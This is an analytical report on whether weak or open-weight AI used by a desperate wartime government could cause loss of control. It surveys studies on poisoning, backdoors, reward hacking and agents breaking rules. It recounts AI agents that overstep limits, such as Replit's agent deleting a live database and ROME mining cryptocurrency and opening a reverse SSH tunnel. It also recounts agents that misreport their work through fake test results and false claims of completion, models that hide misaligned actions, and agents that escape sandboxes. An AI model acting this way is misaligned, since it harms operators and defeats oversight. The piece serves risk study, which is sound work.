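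The tests were easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that it could break into a well-run bank as easily, but they are less reassuring about a collapsing government, which may have removed the safeguards itself and sent its security staff to the front. Even so, breaking into one company's network falls far short of taking over the world.

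### Why a downloaded model can become more capable

A model's abilities at release are a minimum, because people can keep improving how they use it, for example by letting it work longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When researchers reran the same model's failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

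For models released since 2024, this measure has doubled about every 5.7 months. The increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is about 1.8 doublings, so the larger budget raised the measure about as much as roughly ten months of new models would, which is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. Part of the gain may come from giving the model a second chance at tasks it had failed, and an open model might gain less than GPT-5.3 Codex, which is closed. But if the threshold for some dangerous ability lay at eight-hour tasks, a test with the smaller budget would have placed this model well below the threshold and wrongly cleared it.

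Better surrounding software can also make a model more capable. The Firefox researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on early trials and on building a realistic test environment. After that, they could attack each version for about $1,000. Anyone who obtained a finished set-up like theirs could avoid most of the initial cost. Further training can also bring out a model's latent abilities, sometimes with only about a thousand worked examples.

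Improvements like these also help closed models, so open models may remain as far behind as before. But an open model can reach an absolute capability threshold without narrowing that gap.

A release is also permanent because, as AISI points out, anyone can copy the model, pass it on and run it where nobody can monitor it. Anyone who has the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A desperate government could therefore keep a model for years and return to it when somebody finds a better way to use it.

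### What might keep the available AI weak?

Developers might stop publishing the weights of their best models, and some already withhold them. Epoch AI's data list Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service, although Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models. Alibaba published the weights of one of its large Qwen3 models but not those of the larger Qwen3-Max. If every leading developer withheld its best weights, the lag would grow, and a desperate side would have to rely on the last good release and any further capability people could get from it.

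Other developers still publish their models' weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Fasano and colleagues got round its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Moonshot, another Chinese company, planned in early November to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be better at hacking. Governments have not made developers stop. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

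A shortage of computing power is a more immediate limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thousand separate copies would therefore need at least 7,000 chips. Fewer would be needed if each copy worked on several tasks at once, but a government under bombardment and sanctions may struggle to power even a few hundred. The shortage would also make each copy less capable, because the gains from larger token budgets require spare computing power.

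Smaller models partly avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. A side with very little hardware might therefore be no more than a year behind the frontier, so its lack of hardware might not keep it permanently safe from its own AI.

A shortage of chips protects against some harms more than others. At advertised prices, a long attempt on The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. A single break-in that shuts down a power grid might need very little computing, so the shortage offers weak protection against bounded loss of control. Overpowering the rest of humanity would probably require a great many copies working for a long time. A side short of chips could not supply them, so the AI would have to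 find the computing power elsewhere.

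## Are less capable models less misaligned, or only less able to do harm?

A shortage of chips limits the capabilities of a desperate side's AI but doesn't change how it tends to behave. Suppose a crude drone system fires on civilians in 10 of every 1,000 chances, while a more capable system does so in 1 of every 1,000. The crude system is ten times as likely to misbehave. But if the more capable system kills 20 times as many people each time it misbehaves, it does twice as much harm overall.

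The argument from inability would be stronger if weak models also misbehaved less often, and weaker if they misbehaved more.

### Do better models misbehave less?

Anthropic's models have become better behaved as they have become more capable. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic called the model its most capable to date. It was also the best-aligned on almost every measure the company had. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier.

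These figures count against the idea that weak models are inherently safer, but they don't isolate the effect of capability, because developers can also change their training methods between generations and train against faults they found in the previous model. Anthropic's results show that a company can make its models less likely to misbehave while making them more capable. A more capable model might not behave any better without that effort.

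Tests can also make both strong and weak models look better aligned than they are. A strong model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes. A weak model may try to misbehave and fail, so a test that counts only successful attempts would make it look harmless.

In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described misbehaviour by frontier models working as agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. The models sabotaged code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. Case studies like these show that the best models still misbehave, but not whether weaker ones would do so more or less often. To find out, researchers would need to train models of several sizes in the same way and give them all the same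 opportunities to misbehave.

### Why Anthropic's best-aligned model was also its riskiest

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released because of the model's capability (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). In a separate risk update, Anthropic noted that the model was more capable than its predecessors and that people used it more autonomously. The company rated the overall risk very low, but higher than before. It had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and that, in rare cases, earlier versions actively tried to hide them.

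If destructive actions became 31 times rarer, each one would have to do more than 31 times as much damage for the total to rise. Breaking into a company's network can easily do 31 times as much damage as deleting a few files.

Anthropic's ratings are too coarse to settle whether weaker models are safer. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low". Days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same rating to that model, which was less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models, which suggests that risk can rise with capability even below the frontier.

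The ratings also take Anthropic's precautions into account. For Mythos Preview, these included monitoring inside the company, security controls and checks on the training environment. A government that downloaded a similarly capable model and ran it without any of these precautions could not assume that the risk was very low.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". It later explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed these incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Neither alignment problem obviously requires a frontier model.

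In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). It also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the writer Mowshowitz points out that these claims by themselves led Anthropic to a rating of "very low". The company chose "low" because it had become less sure of its reasoning, so the change doesn't mean that it measured an increase in how prone its models are to misbehave.

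Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. If a wealthy company with dedicated safety staff can miss that, a government in retreat could miss much more.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's assessment of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work. This objection matters even more in a war, where a desperate side could suffer a great deal from an AI that has no hidden aim but behaves unpredictably.

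### Consistent errors and erratic ones

An AI can go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

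Artillery gives a simple illustration. Three guns each fire two shells at a target, and all three have the same average squared error.

| Where the two shells land | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 metres too far | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 metres and 14 metres too far | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |
| One 10 metres short, one 10 metres too far | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

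Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All these models are far behind today's frontier, but even a government with very little hardware could run the largest of these Qwen3 models.

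The longer these models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their failures became. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much more erratic. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt. Asking a model once whether it would resist being switched off may therefore reveal little.

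Model size had a less consistent effect. On the science questions, small and large Qwen3 models were about equally erratic when they reasoned for the same length, although the large ones got more answers right. On a general knowledge test, larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models did better overall, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The models learned the right target sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

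This doesn't mean that weaker models are more likely to pursue wrong goals, because incoherence is only the share of a model's total error that is erratic. Suppose a weak model has a total error of 100 and an incoherence of 0.5, while a strong one has a total error of 10 and an incoherence of 0.8. The weak model has 50 units of consistent error and 50 of erratic error, while the strong model has 2 and 8. The strong model's failures are less coherent, but it has far less error of either kind.

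Consistent error isn't always misalignment either, because a drone system with poor vision may make the same mistake every time. The study measured how consistently models failed but did not establish why.

A bigger limitation for wartime use is that the researchers chose tasks with clear right answers and, they believe, no serious flaw in what training rewarded. They warn that if the reward is wrong, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong target more reliably. An army that rewards its drone system for every vehicle stopped is rewarding the wrong thing, and a strong system might pursue that target more effectively than a weak one.

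The two kinds of failure differ in how much harm they can do. Taking over from humanity would require a long series of actions that all serve the same end, and an erratic system would probably undo its own progress. This somewhat supports the claim that weak AI is unlikely to cause strict loss of control. But one wrong action by an erratic system could start a border war.

Operators can reduce erratic errors by running a model several times and averaging its answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so ten attempts cut it to about a tenth, but bias did not change. Averaging is of little use once a system has taken an action that can't be undone, such as a missile strike. The extra attempts also take computing power and time, which a desperate side may lack.

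### How narrow training can spoil a model

A government that downloads an open model will probably want to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the government's own examples. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned regardless of the prompt.

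The study's main finding is that adding harmless examples to a harmful dataset can make the result worse. The dataset contained examples of reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of success instead of doing the task properly. Each example came with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent.

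The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on 970 examples at a time. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to grading scripts and had another AI judge the answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers with the instruction | With an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.3% | About the same |
| Reward hacking only | 6.7% | About the same |
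| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% reward hacking, 73% clean examples | 15.7% | 3.7% |

The first set of examples looked almost harmless by itself. After the researchers replaced most of it with clean examples, the misalignment rate more than doubled, but only when the instruction was present. A new instruction that resembled the original produced part of the effect, with misalignment rates of about 10%. Testing the model trained on the mixture with ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem.

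Another experiment shows why this happens. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

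In the first dataset, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could be the cue for German. The model mostly associates German with the task, the more prominent feature, so it answers ordinary questions in English. The extra lists contain the same task but come from a model that wasn't answering in German, so the name is the better explanation for the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

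L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, which carry the unwanted trait, and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they involve the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, it is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The formula is a simplified hypothesis that doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data can sometimes work without any clean data.

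At least one small model is clearly susceptible to this sort of training, although an earlier result suggested that weaker models might resist it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that teaching GPT-4.1 outdated bird names made it adopt the general outlook of a person from the nineteenth century, and that the effect was much weaker in open models. But when Clarke and colleagues added modern bird names for other users, the rate of nineteenth-century answers to a user named Michael rose from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B. The judge was lenient, so the exact rates may be too high.

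Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off, don't require much capability either. Clarke and colleagues created one in a tiny program that recognises handwritten digits. They also cite Souly and colleagues, who found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents, about 250, was enough to put a backdoor into models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

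### What would haste add?

Removing a model's refusals does not by itself misalign it with its operator, because any harm it then does by following terrible orders is misuse. Misalignment is more likely to come from the data a hurried team uses to retrain the model.

Suppose an army trains an open model on reports from its drone brigades. One brigade exaggerates its successes because headquarters rewards high numbers, and all its reports begin with the brigade's code name. The other brigades write honest reports in the same format. The model could learn to game its performance targets whenever that code name appears. Engineers who tested it without the code name would miss the problem, which would appear only when the first brigade used the model.

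An attacker could also do this on purpose by planting reports where a hurried team would collect them. Checking each report separately might not help, because what a model learns from one set of examples depends on the rest of its training data.

Some precautions would be simple, though a hurried team might skip them. The army could delete code names before training. Clarke and colleagues suggest deleting features that identify where data came from, but they have not tested this. The army could also test the finished model on the exact prompts soldiers will use.

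The evidence for this danger is still limited. Apart from the digit program, Clarke and colleagues experimented on two small models and mostly trained them by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. None of their experiments used military data. The 15.7% figure is the highest rate reached during training, and it measures bad answers to questions rather than harmful actions.

Even so, there is little reason to assume that a weak AI is less inclined to misbehave, and a desperate side's careless retraining could make it more inclined to. A higher chance of misalignment matters much less for takeover than for bounded harm. The earlier illustrative calculation gave the careful user of frontier AI and the reckless user of weak AI the same one-in-ten chance of having a misaligned system. If haste made misalignment certain for the reckless user, that user's chance of causing a takeover would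 rise tenfold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000, which is still half the careful user's 1 in 10,000. The reckless user's chance of causing bounded harm would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which is 20 times the careful user's 1 in 2,000.

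## Can broad permissions and few safeguards make up for weak capability?

An operator may be able to make a weak model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to something important and letting it act without asking. This possibility matters little under the argument from inability, which rests on the assumption that people give AI authority in proportion to its competence. If they do, a weak model will never control anything that matters.

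### Does authority follow competence?

In peacetime the assumption is often sound, because operators usually have a better option than a weak AI. Suppose a state electricity company must decide whether to let an AI system run the national grid unsupervised. Success is worth 100 to the country, and failure, a blackout lasting weeks, is worth −300. Having the company's engineers run the grid instead is worth 80. If the system has a chance p of succeeding, using it is worth 100p − 300(1 − p), or 400p − 300. That exceeds 80 only if p is above 95%, so the company would not let a weak system run the grid unsupervised.

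Now suppose the country is losing a war and most of the engineers have fled. Without the AI the grid will probably collapse, so not using it is worth −250. Using the AI is now the better choice whenever p is above 12.5%. The system is no more competent than before and its failure would do as much harm, but the alternative has become much worse. A leader who expects to lose power either way might accept an even lower chance, since other people would bear the difference between −250 and −300.

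The required chance of success doesn't drop to zero, though. A system with a 5% chance is worth −280, so a government that cares about the grid should still refuse it. On this view, desperate actors give more authority to mediocre AI but not to useless AI, because they gain little by empowering a system that doesn't work.

To apply this rule, the government has to know roughly how well the system works, but the system's own reports may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents that had wide access to their own computers. In several cases, the agents said they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The government also can't tell from a high success rate what else a system might do with the same access.

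Permissions also often come in broad bundles. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that two ways of operating a computer can look equally flexible yet expose it to very different damage. An agent that uses mouse clicks needs many steps to reorganise a set of files, while one that can issue commands directly to the operating system may need only one. But a single mistaken command can delete everything. A hurried team will probably choose the direct method because it works sooner, even if the task needs only a fraction of the permissions it grants.

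### What access adds at a fixed level of capability

Removing restrictions can let a model use more of the ability it has, although it doesn't add any. Stix and colleagues describe capability as a ceiling, and affordances as one factor in how close a system gets to it. A model that knows how to rent computers can't do so until somebody lets it open accounts and manage passwords.

Besides affordances and permissions, their framework includes the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what job it does there. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and, because of complexity and limited time, is likely to spread before anyone can stop it. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. A closely related idea is criticality, which is how much depends on the systems that an AI touches. It is high for power grids, banks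 and cloud computing platforms.

Broad permissions and few safeguards can each turn the same flaw into a bigger problem. For example, a model rewarded in training for short lists of warnings might tend to remove warnings instead of dealing with their causes. An electricity company using this model could increase the danger in three steps without changing the model.

| What the company changes | Before | After |
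|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The model summarises old maintenance records and leaves some warnings out | It summarises live conditions for the control room, and the staff miss an overload |
| Affordances | It can read the alarms | It can also switch them off |
| Permissions | An engineer must approve each switch-off | It can switch off any alarm at once |

Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access its task requires. They expect operators to follow this rule less as AI becomes more useful and as rivals fear falling behind. A desperate side has that fear even if its AI isn't very useful.

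However, they argue that an AI system needs enough capability as well as enough access to create the "state of vulnerability" they warn of, in which one fault could lead to bounded or strict loss of control. The capability needed depends on the harm, ranging from very little for switching off alarms to a great deal for defeating every government that tries to resist.

### What happens when an agent loses sight of the rules?

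Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied the conditions in which AI agents worked while keeping the models the same. The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, built simulated workplaces where each agent had a legitimate job and a safe way to do it. They tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M2.7, hy4-preview, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) and changed three things independently:

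- Pressure: the instructions mentioned a deadline, a shortage of storage or something similar.
- Missing rules: partway through the job, a short summary replaced the agent's full record of its work. The summary kept the goal but left out what the agent must not do. Agents on long jobs often rely on summaries, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.
- Opportunity: a tool became available that would carry out a forbidden action if the agent used it.

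In one job, an agent had to plan how to return a failed online service to an earlier version. Its instructions prohibited it from making the change itself. If a preliminary check failed, which it always did, the agent had to report the problem and wait for the person in charge. hy4-preview asked for approval when the summary kept these instructions, but changed the live service when the summary left them out.

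The researchers counted a run as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action took effect in the simulated world. A forbidden plan or a blocked attempt didn't count. Their main experiment covered six jobs, five models and all eight combinations of the three conditions, with five runs of each, which makes 1,200 runs. Averaged over high and low pressure, with 300 runs in each row, the results were:

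| Rules still in view? | Forbidden action possible? | Runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't cause a forbidden effect when no forbidden action is possible. The last two rows show that losing the rules made violations about six times as common but wasn't necessary for them, since agents committed 28 violations with the rules in full view.

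Pressure mattered less, raising the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was possible. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 11 violations in 30 runs to 19, but MiniMax-M2.7 went from 26 to 24. The experiment put pressure on the agent and not on its operator, so it doesn't show that desperation is harmless. A desperate operator can also remove the rules and make forbidden actions possible.

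Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new jobs, such as handling refunds and replacing security keys, with all three conditions present. The agents caused unauthorised effects in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7, so the choice of model still mattered a great deal. The researchers did not rank the models by capability, so these figures can't show whether weaker models are more likely to break rules.

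When the researchers repeated the same 250 runs with the rules in view, the agents committed no violations. For the four jobs with the most violations, they also gave the agents summaries that kept the rules. These 100 runs, which brought the total to 1,800, also had no violations, compared with a violation rate of 87% when the summaries left the rules out.

Operators' choices could therefore move the rate from zero to 62% with each model's capability unchanged. The harm was simulated, and most of it would count only as deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. How much of it was misalignment is also debatable. Many of these violations would probably count as mistakes under Google DeepMind's scheme, because an agent that can no longer see an instruction to wait cannot know that its operator wants it to wait. The 28 violations that occurred while the agent could see the rules are better evidence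 of misalignment.

Keeping a list of prohibitions in front of an agent requires almost no resources, so even a desperate side could use this safeguard, but someone has to write the list first. If a government authorises its AI to do whatever it judges necessary, no action is unauthorised. The violation rate in a test like this would then be zero by definition, even though the live service would still go down.

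### Trying, succeeding and giving up

A violation requires an agent to try something out of bounds and its surroundings to let the attempt succeed. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes the chance of a violation on each attempt as

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and b is the chance that the try succeeds. The agent may instead finish the job properly, with chance s, or stop and ask for help, with chance g. If none of these happens, it tries again. With constant chances, the probability of a violation within K attempts is

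F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K], where h = s + g + e

The next table applies this formula to three illustrative cases. The careful operator's barriers block 19 of every 20 attempts at a forbidden action, and the agent can stop and ask for help. The reckless operator has no barriers, and the agent has nobody to ask.

| Operator and model | a | b | s | g | Violation within 10 attempts | No limit on attempts |
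|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, strong model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Reckless, strong model | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Reckless, weak model | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 8.8% | 33% |

Recklessness makes the strong model about 28 times as likely to commit a violation within ten attempts. The weak model does worse still because it finishes the job less often and so makes more attempts, although it is no more likely to try anything forbidden on a given attempt. A weak model might try forbidden things less often, because some of them take skill. If its value of a were half as large, its figures would fall to 4.5%, which is safer than the strong model, and 20%, which is still more dangerous. These figures measure how likely a violation is, not how much harm it does.

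Experiments that Bouke reviews suggest that barriers and a way to give up can both limit misbehavior. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in only 41%. In another, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, but on only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A losing side may set up its agents just as badly and have no staff free to answer when they ask for help.

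Impossible tasks make the problem worse. During an OpenAI test in 2026, about 1,200 agents used an improvised, unauthorised message board, and about 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A government that is losing will probably set its AI many impossible tasks, such as supplying a city when every road into it is closed.

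Bouke also audited 22 incidents that developers and researchers had disclosed between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, an agent affected something outside the limits its operator had set. In 19, the agent could reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The sample probably exaggerates how often barriers fail, because people seldom report attempts that a barrier stopped. Most of the incidents involved leading companies' models, so they show that poor barriers are common but not that weak models are equally good at getting past them.

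### Three agents that did unintended damage

Some models well below today's frontier have caused real trouble when they had enough access. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business run by Jason Lemkin. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent also produced fake data and false test results.

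The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could undo the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and the San Francisco news site SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the recovery from a backup. The agent could do this much damage because it had access to the live database while it was still developing the software. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit began separating development databases from live ones in response.

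The deletion was a mere deviation, easy to contain because there was a backup, not because the agent's ability was limited. If a ministry had lost its backups in an air raid, the same deletion could be permanent. Such an agent also no longer requires frontier AI. Current estimates put open models less than a year behind closed ones, so a desperate side can now download a model at least as capable as the best models of July 2025.

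In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave AI agents too much access, letting them run any command and rewrite their own instructions. The agents were built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messaging services, persistent memory and a computer's controls. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

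One agent had to keep an email secret but had no tool for deleting messages. It disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information or used up computing resources. The project's website (Bau Lab, 2026) lists one of the Claude agents in the cases about obeying strangers and overloading a system, so a better model didn't prevent these failures. The damage stayed small because the researchers had confined each agent to an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with nothing important on it.

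This study also partly supports the reply that empowering a weak system achieves little. The agents often got stuck during their own setup and rarely used their freedom to work alone. Even an agent told to act autonomously kept asking people what to do. Faults in the OpenClaw software may explain part of this. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could carry out limited tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Wide access therefore let the agents break things while making them only slightly more useful.

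ROME, the third agent, misbehaved without anyone trying to provoke it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes ROME's developers as affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. They were training ROME by trial and error on tasks that required writing and running code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

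The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept recurring in different training runs. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that they compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that ROME had run the code responsible. It had used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. In one case it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer get past a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The tasks neither included nor required any of this.

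ROME was a mid-capability model. It solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and 24.7% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through typed commands. Its developers had already given it chips, permission to run code and a way to reach the internet, so it didn't have to break into a data centre to get computing power. The known harm was wasted computing, higher costs and legal risk. Staff discovered this by investigating alerts from a separate security system that monitored the network. A side that had switched off its monitoring might have noticed only that training was running slowly.

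### Why did ChaosGPT achieve nothing?

ChaosGPT, the 2023 agent with orders to destroy humanity, had a far worse goal than any of these three and did less damage. It could use the internet and post on social media, but nobody had given it control of a database or a company's servers. Its failure doesn't show how much access matters, because the models of 2023 were also much weaker than those of 2025 and 2026.

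The goal itself was also much harder. If an agent succeeds at each step of a plan 90% of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan, it will complete a 100-step plan only about once in 38,000 tries. Real agents can recover from some failures, but opponents also make later steps harder. Destroying humanity takes far more steps than deleting a database, which takes only one if its owner has already provided the access. No operator can provide access to everything needed to destroy humanity.

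Broad permissions can therefore make up for weak capability where the operator's own systems already have the power to do harm. The earlier illustrative calculation gave a reckless user of weak AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing bounded harm, but it included only harm after an escape. Suppose the same user also puts the AI in charge of a national grid. If the AI has a 1 in 10 chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a blackout that costs more than $1.4 billion, this adds a risk of 1 in 100. That is 20 times the careful user's total risk of 1 in 2,000. It adds almost nothing to the risk of takeover, because an AI that controls one country's grid is still very far from controlling the world.

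An operator can hand an AI only what the operator controls, so a faction that holds one besieged city can hand over less than a government that runs a country. That limit is much less reassuring if the government has powerful weapons, or if its AI can copy itself onto other people's computers.

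## What could a weak AI do if it were given weapons or a say in command?

An AI system that controls weapons can do harm without escaping from the computer it runs on. Suppose it runs an air-defence battery with 16 missiles and can launch one every ten seconds. If it started firing at airliners, it could launch all 16 in less than three minutes. Its operators could then easily switch it off, but too late to save the passengers on the planes it had hit.

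The damage in this example depends mainly on the number and range of the missiles, since a crude system and a highly capable one would both run out after 16 shots.

An AI can also affect a war without controlling any weapons, by telling commanders what the radar shows or advising them on what to do next. The harm then depends on how much the commanders rely on it.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

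Even simple automation can contribute to unintended deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classifies the objects on its radar by rules that engineers wrote. Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shoot-downs, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system fires only if an operator approves when it is in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it when it is in automatic mode.

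The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists several causes. Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

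The Patriot crew decided to fire, but they had only about a minute to choose. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The US military's own investigation concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

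Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Patriot fired, and its interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

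Patriot was otherwise very successful. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and that none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot units millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. If there were two million chances, the two shoot-downs would be an error rate of one in a million. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

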